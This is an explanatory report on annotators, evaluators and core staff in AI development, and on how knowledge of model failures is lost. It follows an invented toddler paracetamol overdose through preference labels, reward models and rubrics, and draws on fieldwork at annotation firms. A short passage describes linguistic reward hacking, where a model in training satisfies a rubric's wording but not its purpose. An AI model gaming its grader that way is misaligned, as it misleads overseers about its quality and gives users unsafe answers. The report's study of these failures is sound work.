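# Contract annotators, evaluators and core staff in AI development, and who knows how models fail

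## How annotators, evaluators and core staff divide the work

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns from a vast body of text. People then show it what a good answer looks like and judge the answers it gives. Many of these people are annotators who do not work for the company that makes the chatbot. Annotators write, label, rank or rate data for pay, often through a vendor, a firm that supplies annotators or their output to AI developers. Companies also call them raters, labellers or tutors. A developer's core staff are the employees who design training, interpret the results and take part in release decisions. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside the developer, test a model's abilities or safety.

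This division of labour affects what a developer knows about its own product. Annotators spend their working days reading model output but seldom have a say in what the company trains or releases. Core staff do have a say, but they mostly see the output as scores and samples.

### One wrong dose, stage by stage

In an invented case, the parent of a 12-kilogram toddler asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give. A usual single dose is about 15 milligrams per kilogram, which is 180 milligrams for this child, up to four times a day. The chatbot answers 720 milligrams, the maximum for a whole day, and adds that the parent can repeat it every six hours. The answer is fluent and contains no warning.

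The error could enter as early as the example answers, which annotators write from a prompt and a guideline for the model to imitate. A nurse will write 180 milligrams, but someone without medical training may copy the daily figure from a leaflet by mistake, and then the error is in the training data before any model has made it. Annotators usually don't see what the model later does with their answers. Models now do part of this work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told investors in late 2026 that it increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data.

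Annotators also compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, an investor research report, describes people going through thousands of outputs by hand, ranking them and flagging unsafe ones. Each choice becomes a preference label, and the developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, whose scores guide the chatbot's training. Suppose one answer confidently gives a dose of 720 milligrams and the other gives 180 with three sentences of warnings. An annotator in a hurry, with no medical knowledge, could well prefer the first. A colleague who spots the error in the first picks the second, but her label looks the same as that of someone who picked it for its tone. Unless the form has a comment box or a flag for factual errors, nobody records her reason.

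For specialist subjects, developers commission rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. For a question about a child's medicine dose, a paediatrician might require that the answer use the child's weight, state the gap between doses and tell the parent to check the strength on the bottle. Other people, or another model, then grade responses against her list. A response that gives the wrong dose, 720 milligrams, could meet every criterion because she took the correct dose for granted and left it off the list.

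Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail to find its weaknesses. Core staff, outside specialists and ordinary annotators all do it. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, reports that workers in lawsuits against the vendor Scale AI described having to converse with a chatbot about subjects such as how to poison a person. A red teamer testing our dose question would change the wording (pounds for kilograms, two children instead of one) until the model gave a wrong answer. She would then know which phrasing causes the error, but not how many parents write that way.

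Before release, core staff and sometimes outside evaluators run the model through large sets of questions and look mainly at overall results, such as the share of correct medical answers and how it has changed since the last version. They can open individual transcripts, but nobody reads them all. Anthropic says that Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits too, as Rai also reported.

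After release, the evidence comes from users. Some press a thumbs-down button, and reviewers read samples of conversations or test the live system with questions. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational corporations, reports that annotators do a growing share of this checking. A reviewer may see the parent's question and the wrong answer, but she will probably never learn whether the parent gave the dose.

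### The tiers and their size

The people in these stages often work on the same product but have different employers, pay, access and security, an arrangement known as tiered employment. Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how many of these workers there are. Big technology companies usually do not disclose which data-work firms they use, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness. Silva's investigation of March 2026, the best account so far, identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva used only public information, so the true number is probably higher. Crunchbase, a business database, lists almost 500 companies active in collecting and labelling AI data.

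Core staff are the easiest group to count. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026. Both totals include people in sales and other functions, so the group that shapes training or a release is smaller.

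A few developers employ annotators directly. Annotators were the largest team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2025, when layoffs cut the membership of their Slack channel from 1,500 to just over 1,000, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reports that the company still had hundreds of annotators in mid-2026, while its competitors relied largely on contractors from outside firms. Working for the same employer as the core staff does not by itself give annotators the same authority.

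Vendor employees work for outsourcing firms such as Sama, TELUS Digital or Appen, sometimes working largely within the client's systems. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a Kenyan annotator who spent more than a decade at Sama says that everything in her work on Meta's AI products ran on Meta's software except Sama's time tracking. This tier also exists in wealthy countries. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15, describe complex webs of contractors there as well.

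Platform freelancers find work through online marketplaces, mostly as independent contractors, though that status is in dispute. A proposed class action accuses the vendor Surge AI of misclassifying annotators who worked on Meta and OpenAI systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). Mercor (2026), one of the larger marketplaces, says it bills AI labs and pays contractors in dozens of countries. It advertises more than 5 million experts, but Sacra puts the number active in a given week at more than 30,000, alongside some 400 full-time employees. Mercor's reported payouts of more than $4 million a day and average contracted rate of $90 an hour allow a rough cross-check. If both figures describe the same work, they imply about 44,000 paid hours a day, or some 5,500 people working eight-hour days, slightly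 more than Anthropic's entire staff.

Outside evaluators are a much smaller group of research nonprofits, government institutes and testing firms, and they depend on the access the developer grants. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will let some of them work embedded in the company. The roles of evaluator and vendor also overlap, because the vendor Mercor builds public benchmarks, including a set of 1,749 legal tasks made with the legal-software company Harvey.

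### What the work pays

The Kenyan annotator at Sama earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax, or roughly $1.30 an hour at twenty-two eight-hour shifts a month. A Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms told AFP she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. A survey of 752 platform workers in 94 countries, summarised by Outsource Accelerator, found that they earned an average of $2.15 an hour after counting unpaid time such as job searches and tests. The survey covers all kinds of online platform work, not only AI. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the equivalent of the minimum wage wherever it operates.

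Specialists work in a different market. Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, lists work in biology, Malay and Spanish-language coding at $30 to $50 an hour. Zach Robertson, a Stanford computer science student, says in Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) that he was surprised to get $100 an hour for writing difficult reasoning questions for OpenAI. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon found Mercor listings at $60 to $80 for biology PhDs, $150 for finance experts and $200 for physicians. The physicians' job was a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, so these rates are a poor guide to yearly income.

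Core staff can earn far more. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

Hourly rates in the annotation tiers mainly reflect scarce expertise and the local labour market, so they are a poor guide to how much influence an annotator has. A physician earning $200 an hour may fill in the same kind of form as a generalist earning $2, and like the generalist may have no way to reach the people who design the training.

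### Why developers outsource

Developers have sound reasons to use outside contractors. They may need thousands of people for a few weeks and then none. Sacra reports that a single project at Mercor can involve more than 5,000 contractors, and no developer could sensibly hire that many employees for one batch of data and then dismiss them. xAI tried to hire its specialists directly but paused in 2026, at least partly because its human resources department often could not process new candidates, people with knowledge of the matter told Perfil.

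Developers also use contractors because the work covers so many subjects. As chatbots improve, fewer people can judge their answers in chemistry, tax or a less common language, and a developer doesn't need a permanent employee for each. Demand also changes. Appen, a large vendor, stated that its customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities". In 2024 Google, citing efficiency, ended a contract that had brought in about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. The arrangement gave Google flexibility, but it meant that the annotators' work could stop at any time.

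Confidentiality is another reason, though it is more an argument for telling outside workers little than for using them. Training data reveal what a developer is working on and where its model is weak. When Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025, Google cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep its strategy and data from Meta. Spreading work over several vendors prevents any one of them from seeing all of it, and non-disclosure agreements restrict what vendors can disclose about the parts they do see. Confidentiality explains why an annotator might not know which model she is rating, but not why the task form should have no space for what she noticed.

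### Four kinds of knowledge about a failure

Annotators mostly know about the dose error from having seen it. Core staff are better placed to know how often it occurs, what caused it and what the developer has already tried, since they have the totals, the training data and the history of past attempts. The cause might be a batch of example answers that mixed up daily and single doses, and the team might have already tried and withdrawn a fix that made the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines. Even core staff can have gaps. Robertson's group at Stanford found that AI researchers do not always fully understand the annotation pipeline they depend on.

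These kinds of knowledge can differ greatly. Suppose the model makes the dose error at random, once in every 2,000 answers about children's medicines, and 1,000 annotators each read 100 such answers. Together they should see the error about 50 times. But each annotator has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and hardly anyone sees it twice, so it looks like a one-off slip to those who do. A release test with 500 questions of the same kind would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing the error. The annotators can therefore collectively have much better evidence of a rare failure than the release test provides, but none of them will know this unless somebody combines what they have seen.

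The numbers are based on the assumption that annotators recognise the error, and many would not. An annotator's sense of how often errors occur is also unreliable. If her queue consists of prompts that red teamers designed to make the model fail, she will think the model is far worse than its users do.

After checking four hundred dosing answers, a nurse may feel that the model is about to go wrong, even though she has counted nothing and cannot say what gives it away. This is tacit knowledge, which a person has learned from practice and has not written down or cannot fully write down. A comment box or a debriefing can capture what she could write down but has not. To use the rest, the developer needs her to review the next batch of answers alongside people who can change the training.

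### Authority, and five questions

Those people hold what organisations call a decision right, a recognised authority to change, delay or stop something, such as a guideline, a training run or a release. An annotator can usually mark an answer down and perhaps skip or flag the task. Her vendor's project manager can pass a concern on. The developer decides whether to rewrite the guideline or hold back the model.

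Annotators need a way to tell that authority about failures the task form does not ask about. Commercial pressure can make such reporting harder. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, which may make the vendor reluctant to criticise the client's instructions. Freelancers have their own reasons to stay silent. One lawsuit against Scale AI, reported by the Los Angeles Times, alleges that workers who questioned its payment practices on Slack abruptly lost access to the app. If this happened, anyone who saw it would hesitate to dispute a guideline there, even though the workers' complaint was about pay.

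A reader can trace a warning through such an organisation by asking five questions, whether the workers rate chatbots in Nairobi or maintain a petrochemical plant in Texas.

1. Who saw the failure? It may have been one tester with a full transcript, or fifty annotators who each saw it once.
2. What did they record? A preference label keeps the choice and loses the reason. A written report can keep both.
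3. Who received the record? A note that reaches the vendor's quality team has not necessarily reached the developer.
4. Who could act on it? The recipient may have understood the problem perfectly and had no decision right over the guideline or the release.
5. What remained afterwards? Labels stay in the developer's database when a contract ends, and the people who could explain them leave. Whatever the organisation still knows at that point is its institutional memory.

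## OpenAI's first instruction-following models and their forty labellers

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text a user typed. In one example, when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a family of models, to follow instructions instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the people who helped train these models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model output. They worked closely with the researchers and could ask them questions in a chat room. Their judgements improved the models so much that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has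 175 billion.

### How the forty worked

OpenAI found its contractors on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and through the vendor Scale AI. To screen candidates, it asked them to flag sensitive text and rank several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement on the flags and rankings and a mark of 6 for the writing, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

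Two of the four tests rewarded candidates for agreeing with the researchers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a clear selection effect. It could also affect who notices failures, because a candidate who spotted a problem the researchers had overlooked could have lost marks for it.

The researchers trained the people they hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in the chat room. They amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, and they used the same labelling interface themselves. They deliberately kept the team small, since close contact is easier with a few people who work full time. The researchers still made the decisions, but an annotator who found that the guideline didn't cover maximum doses could message them directly.

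The contractors seem to have liked the arrangement. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions were clear, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, and some praised the researchers' helpfulness. But the survey is weak evidence about failures, because about half the team did not answer, OpenAI ran it, and none of its five statements concerned what happened after a contractor raised a problem.

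The contractors agreed with one another on which answer was better 72.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same sources without screening them, and kept their labels out of the training data. This second group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make the contractors agree with one another more. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. None of these figures measures accuracy, because two people who both miss an overdose still agree.

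### Eleven flags

Before ranking the answers, the contractors rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. They could mark that an answer invented facts, failed to follow the instruction, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The overdose from the earlier example, 720 milligrams of paracetamol for a toddler who should get 180, would count as harmful advice.

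The reward model learned only from the rankings. The researchers used the flags to compare finished models, and found that InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 against 41 per cent) on tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied. Most of the other flags, including harmful advice, came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models. A contractor could correctly flag a dangerous dose, but researchers would see only a total too small to interpret unless they opened that answer.

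OpenAI also tried a flag for "potentially harmful" output but dropped it because the contractors had to speculate about how people would use the text. They saw prompts without the surrounding context. They also had instructions to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which is sensible but means that a dosing question, for example, gets no label if they skip it.

While collecting training data, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order for the final evaluations. It also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. Anyone reading the output could have noticed the hedging, but only someone who knew the instructions and the training method could have connected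 it with its probable cause.

### From a ranking to a score

For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. The researchers dropped pairs that the contractor ranked as tied.

The 36 pairs still reflect only one person's view of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, matching the training data too closely and doing worse on new cases. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

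The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. A standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-rewarded response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to about 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps. To fit the model, researchers adjust its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs.

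Suppose 100 annotators compare A, the fluent answer with the 720-milligram dose, with B, the answer with 180 milligrams and three sentences of warnings. Of these, 85 prefer A and 15 reject it because they spotted the overdose. If P is the probability that the formula gives to A, the best fit maximises 85 log P + 15 log(1 − P), which happens when P = 0.85. The gap d = r_A − r_B is then ln(85/15), or about 1.73 in favour of the overdose.

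Had the 15 disliked A's tone instead, the gap would also be 1.73, because the formula has no place for a reason.

A real reward model would not give a gap of exactly 1.73, because the same parameters also have to score responses to thousands of other prompts. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most of its data could not show a split like this. In our example, there is an 85 per cent chance that the single label favours A. With only one label, or when a developer reduces 100 votes to the majority choice, a wider gap always fits the data better, so the gap grows until training stops or other examples limit it.

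The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If we leave out an extra term that OpenAI added to preserve general skills, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(d/β), where d is the reward gap between the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. OpenAI set β at 0.02, so a gap of 1.73 gives a multiplier with 38 digits. Actual training stops far short of this ideal but pushes towards it, so answer B may disappear from the chatbot's output even if about 15 per cent of annotators prefer it.

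### Keeping the reason, and the cost

A developer who attributes a minority vote to taste, rather than treating it as a hidden warning, will usually be right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other, after the researchers excluded cases with only ties or slight preferences. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

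Still, when Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs and classified them by hand, they found that errors played a part in 14 per cent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24 per cent in the second. Standard reward models scored the two answers in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which annotators agreed. The team's remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single one. It was clearly better at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones, which would help a developer decide which answers to reread, though the spread does not show why people disagreed.

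If the contractors had spent one minute writing a comment on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, the work would have taken about 550 hours and cost some $50,000 at the average rate of $90 an hour reported for Mercor. Reading the comments would be harder, because it would take up core staff's time. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which a system infers general criteria from experts' comments on particular passages, tests them by predicting further comments, and revises them. If several nurses write "daily maximum, not single dose", the system could produce a criterion that applies to every later answer about medicines.

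An annotator can add a severity flag in seconds, and a developer can use it to weight the labels. If each label with a danger flag counted six times, the 15 dissenters would count as much as 90 people and the gap would become ln(85/90), about −0.06, slightly in favour of the safe answer. But flagged labels from careless or malicious annotators would also count six times, so someone must check the flags.

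Annotators also have to notice a problem before they can flag it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They add that annotators are often paid a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to hurry. Sending questions to experts by topic avoids relying on a generalist to flag them. In the InstructGPT test data, 3.9 per cent of prompts asked for advice. If the same share held in training, having physicians review those prompts at $200 an hour, with ten minutes for each set of answers, would cost about $43,000. Having them review all 33,000 prompts would cost $1.1 million. These assumptions are invented but not extravagant, and they suggest that cost is a poor reason to skip expert review of medical advice, though a good reason not to have experts review every prompt.

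### Extension, evidence and authority

How a developer should treat the 15 dissenters depends on what it hired the annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about something the designers do not know. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have their own authority to settle how a system should behave.

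| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | As noise, which designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | By agreement among annotators | A majority of competent judges will usually do |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Neither check fits | Keep the percentages, because the split is the finding |
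| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither check fits | As a matter of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne reasonably classes InstructGPT as extension, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences as researchers. But parts of the project fit another role. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which makes sense if candidates may know things the researchers do not. Coyne argues that when the instructions asked whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, an annotator could not be sure whether to apply company policy, her own view or the standards of her community.

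Coyne recommends treating annotators as sources of evidence on medicine doses, since designers know the facts no better than they do. He accepts majority labels for such questions. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large group's majority is very probably right if each judge is right more often than not and they decide independently. The overdose case fails the first condition because most annotators cannot judge a dose, so hiring more of them only makes a wrong majority more likely. Coyne would choose annotators for their expertise, which solves the problem only if someone has recognised that a question about a feverish toddler is a medical one.

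The other two roles work no better for these labels. Designers who see annotators as an extension of themselves can overrule the 85, and surely would if they knew about the dose, but they can't learn about it from the labels. As for authority, few people would want a representative assembly to vote on pharmacology, though Coyne thinks it suitable for some political questions. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate streams, each with its own rules for hiring and counting. That would be more expensive, and he concedes that a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each stream when they conflict.

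If a developer calls its annotators independent experts but overrules them whenever it likes, it can also appear to share responsibility that it has kept. Coyne compares this to laundering. InstructGPT was fairly candid by that measure, since its researchers said whose preferences they were using.

### When models do the grading

Ranking answers no longer requires a person. Coyne calls feedback from AI models a major new trend, much cheaper than human feedback and about as good on benchmarks in early studies. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document on the values and behaviour it wants from the model. It explained that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors did the ranking. In Coyne's terms, the designers now apply their judgement by writing the principles,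 and the model interprets words such as "harmful" using what it learned in training. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many of these rankings a person checks.

Rubrics give the grading model a more specific list of criteria. In the version *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, a model marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the reward is the share of passes. Under the paediatrician's three criteria from the earlier example (the child's weight, the gap between doses, the strength on the bottle), the 720-milligram answer, an overdose, can earn the full reward of 1. If she adds a fourth criterion, that a single dose must not exceed 15 milligrams per kilogram, the overdose's reward falls to 0.75. A correct answer that omits the strength on the bottle also gets 0.75, so she needs weights to separate the two. With a weight of 7 on the dose limit and 1 on each of the other criteria, the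 overdose scores 0.3 and the correct answer 0.9.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rubric shows which criteria an answer met and which it violated, whereas a comparison of two answers reduces every consideration to one choice. With rubric records, a core employee could search for every answer that failed on dosage. This works only for failures that the rubric's author foresaw. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), which includes work done at Meta, also warns that rubrics often omit relevant criteria, include overlapping ones or reward the wrong thing.

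Experts can also recognise quality that they did not put on a list. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had varied the instructions to the model to produce answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Lawyers who compared two answers and picked the better one recovered that order far more reliably than lawyers who scored answers against expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 no relation, and comparisons took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller on single judgements. The study covered one field, with one set of rubrics and an artificial order of quality, so it does not show that comparisons are better in general. Yang and colleagues also cite 2025 work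 in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. Still, the *JudgmentBench* result suggests that a developer who keeps only the rubric loses part of what the expert knew.

Expert reading can be affordable too. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for some 3,070 judgements, or roughly $16 each.

Developers are nonetheless under pressure to have models write the rubrics as well, because experts cannot write one for every prompt. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes rubrics written by people, by models and by both together. *RubricBench* (2026) finds that models judge answers less accurately with their own rubrics than with human ones, and that more computing time does not close the gap. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a risk specific to written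 criteria, called linguistic reward hacking. A model in training learns to satisfy the wording of a rubric but not its purpose. For example, it might end every answer about medicines with a reminder to check the bottle, whether or not the dose it gave was right.

A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) illustrates how the reading of answers shifts from people to a model. It used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 in all. Training made five passes over four-fifths of the prompts, with eight answers to each prompt per pass. That implies nearly 13,000 answers and some 95,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, all from a model. The average score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The experts curated the criteria before training, so they did not need to see any of the training answers.

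People still read model output in such a system, but at different points. Experts may study sample answers while drafting criteria, annotators or researchers may check some of the grading model's grades, and core staff open transcripts when a score looks odd. Each of them reads a selection that someone made for a purpose, whereas OpenAI's contractors read everything they ranked, including answers nobody had reason to suspect. If the grading model has no criterion for the dose and the scores look normal, the parent may well be the first person to read the answer containing the overdose.

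Outsiders can't easily tell how far OpenAI itself has moved in this direction. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, described the hiring, screening and demographics of the InstructGPT contractors but found no similar information for GPT-4 or later work.

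## Annotation companies in Argentina, Bulgaria and India

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT could message the researchers who wrote their instructions. At the annotation companies that academics studied between 2019 and 2022, a question had to pass through several layers of managers to reach the client, and many never did. These companies mostly labelled images for older kinds of AI, such as systems that recognise pedestrians or damaged cars. Some of the academics sat beside annotators as they worked, and others interviewed people on both sides of the contract, so their studies show in detail where knowledge about the data was not passed on.

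### Sofia and Buenos Aires

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies in June and July 2019. The Buenos Aires company employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, whom it paid by the picture. Some of the study's 24 interviews were with managers at annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

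A Spanish client sent the company in Sofia photographs of damaged cars and a PDF of step-by-step instructions. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage and classified its type and severity. Ali (all names here are code names) ran the project day to day. He didn't know what the labels were for and hadn't asked, because the instructions normally contained everything he needed. Eva, the company's founder, believed the client was building an app for insurance claims but wasn't certain. When annotators drew their outlines differently, Ali called them into the office and worked with them until the outlines matched.

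It is reasonable for the client to decide what counts as severe damage in its own product and for the annotators to apply that judgement to thousands of photographs, the first of Coyne's three roles. But an annotator who doesn't know the purpose of the work can't tell whether a kind of damage missing from the list matters.

The same company also labelled family photographs for a facial recognition model. The client's emailed instructions were to draw a box around each face and assign a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no label for people from the Middle East, where almost all the annotators came from. The age bands overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be labelled either a boy or a man. Nobody on the team had asked Ali any questions about the project. When a researcher asked him how he could tell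 that someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said that everything was clear.

Their silence is hard to interpret. The annotators told Miceli and colleagues that the labels were obvious, but most of them had limited English, and Eva had suggested whom to interview. Anna, an intern at the company, said that the staff lacked the vocabulary to explain such categories to the refugees. She also thought clients would prefer a company that didn't ask too many questions. Eva called the project controversial but doubted that her clients would spend time or money examining bias.

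A team of annotators in Buenos Aires once chose the categories itself, when a large local corporation gave several companies the same trial job of counting vehicles in video from a petrol station. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own class. The annotators found this freedom uncomfortable. Nati, the quality analyst, explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most. This was sensible because they were competing for a contract, but it isn't the same as working out which classes suited the video.

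Elisabeth, who reviewed other annotators' work, said that when she couldn't settle a doubt, she asked the team leader, who asked the quality department, who asked the client. On an earlier project she had been sure of her interpretation until the client said it was all wrong, and she concluded that she had been mistaken. She may have been, but the companies kept no record of who settled such questions or on what grounds, so nobody could check. Miceli and colleagues warn that undocumented knowledge of this kind disappears when workers leave.

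They interpret all this through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification so that it comes to seem natural. A simpler explanation, which they partly accept and which also fits much of the evidence, is that people with tight deadlines like clear instructions and short lists of categories. Annotators took their doubts to their superiors more often than they discussed them with one another.

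### Dry grass and gravel

Many of the annotators in Sofia, and some in Buenos Aires, knew little about how their labels would be used in machine learning. Evidence from India suggests that technical knowledge alone isn't enough for annotators to contribute more. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators there. All had degrees in engineering or technology, and most labelled images for self-driving cars. Employers had tested applicants' programming, but none of the 25 needed to program on the job.

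One of them had to label the grass along a roadside. The client rejected his team's work because they hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. He explained that the two are easier to tell apart in summer pictures, but the team had to label pictures from every season. He also argued that the distinction sometimes made no difference, because the car kept 30 centimetres from any object it detected and so would never reach the ground behind a fence. He did not persuade those above him, who attributed the argument to laziness.

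He may have been wrong, since the client's engineers could have needed the boundary for a purpose he didn't know about. But nobody gave him such a reason, and if he was right, the client kept paying for detail it didn't need. Only one of the 25 annotators described a suggestion that a client adopted, which was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labelling tool.

Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google Research, also interviewed 10 industry experts, most of them managers at annotation companies, and 12 practitioners who used annotated data in research or products. Each group knew a different part of the process.

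The annotators knew the faults in their tools and practical ways to do the work better. One knew that a tool shifted the boxes out of place shortly before it crashed, an error that automatic checks missed. He had also learned to look through a whole folder of images before labelling the first, because it reduced his mistakes. The induction course, which contained only a brief introduction to machine learning, didn't teach such habits. Annotators often learned them from colleagues during training for a particular project, though companies sometimes skipped this training to save time. People who joined a project midway learned by sitting next to someone experienced.

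Managers had the targets and the error rates. At many companies, a checker looked at every file, a senior checker took a random sample and a project manager did a final check. Together these checks brought accuracy to around 98 per cent. Problems went to the client only if none of these people could solve them.

The practitioners knew little about who the annotators were, how they had trained or how they did the tasks, and had no direct way to contact them. Two of the 12 thought contact was unnecessary, but more believed that knowing how people produced the data would improve it. Only one practitioner's company regularly told annotators how their labels had improved the model. That practitioner's team also hid test questions among the ordinary tasks to find annotators who were struggling.

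Practitioners partly chose this distance. They paid annotation companies more than they would have paid crowdsourcing platforms because the companies handled recruitment, training and checking, and some practitioners didn't want their engineers to spend time managing workers. That is a fair reason to have a manager in between, but it doesn't explain why so little information came back through the manager.

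All eight experts who ran annotation companies said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. If the average stay is 15 months, a company has to replace about four-fifths of its annotators every year. One expert's company had in-house annotators in the United States who had stayed for more than three years, while those it hired through other firms kept changing, so the work alone doesn't seem to explain the high turnover.

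### Accuracy scores and skipped tasks

Teju, an annotator in India, had to decide whether two products in an online catalogue were the same, but couldn't tell whether one was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the description and weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip the task, because managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

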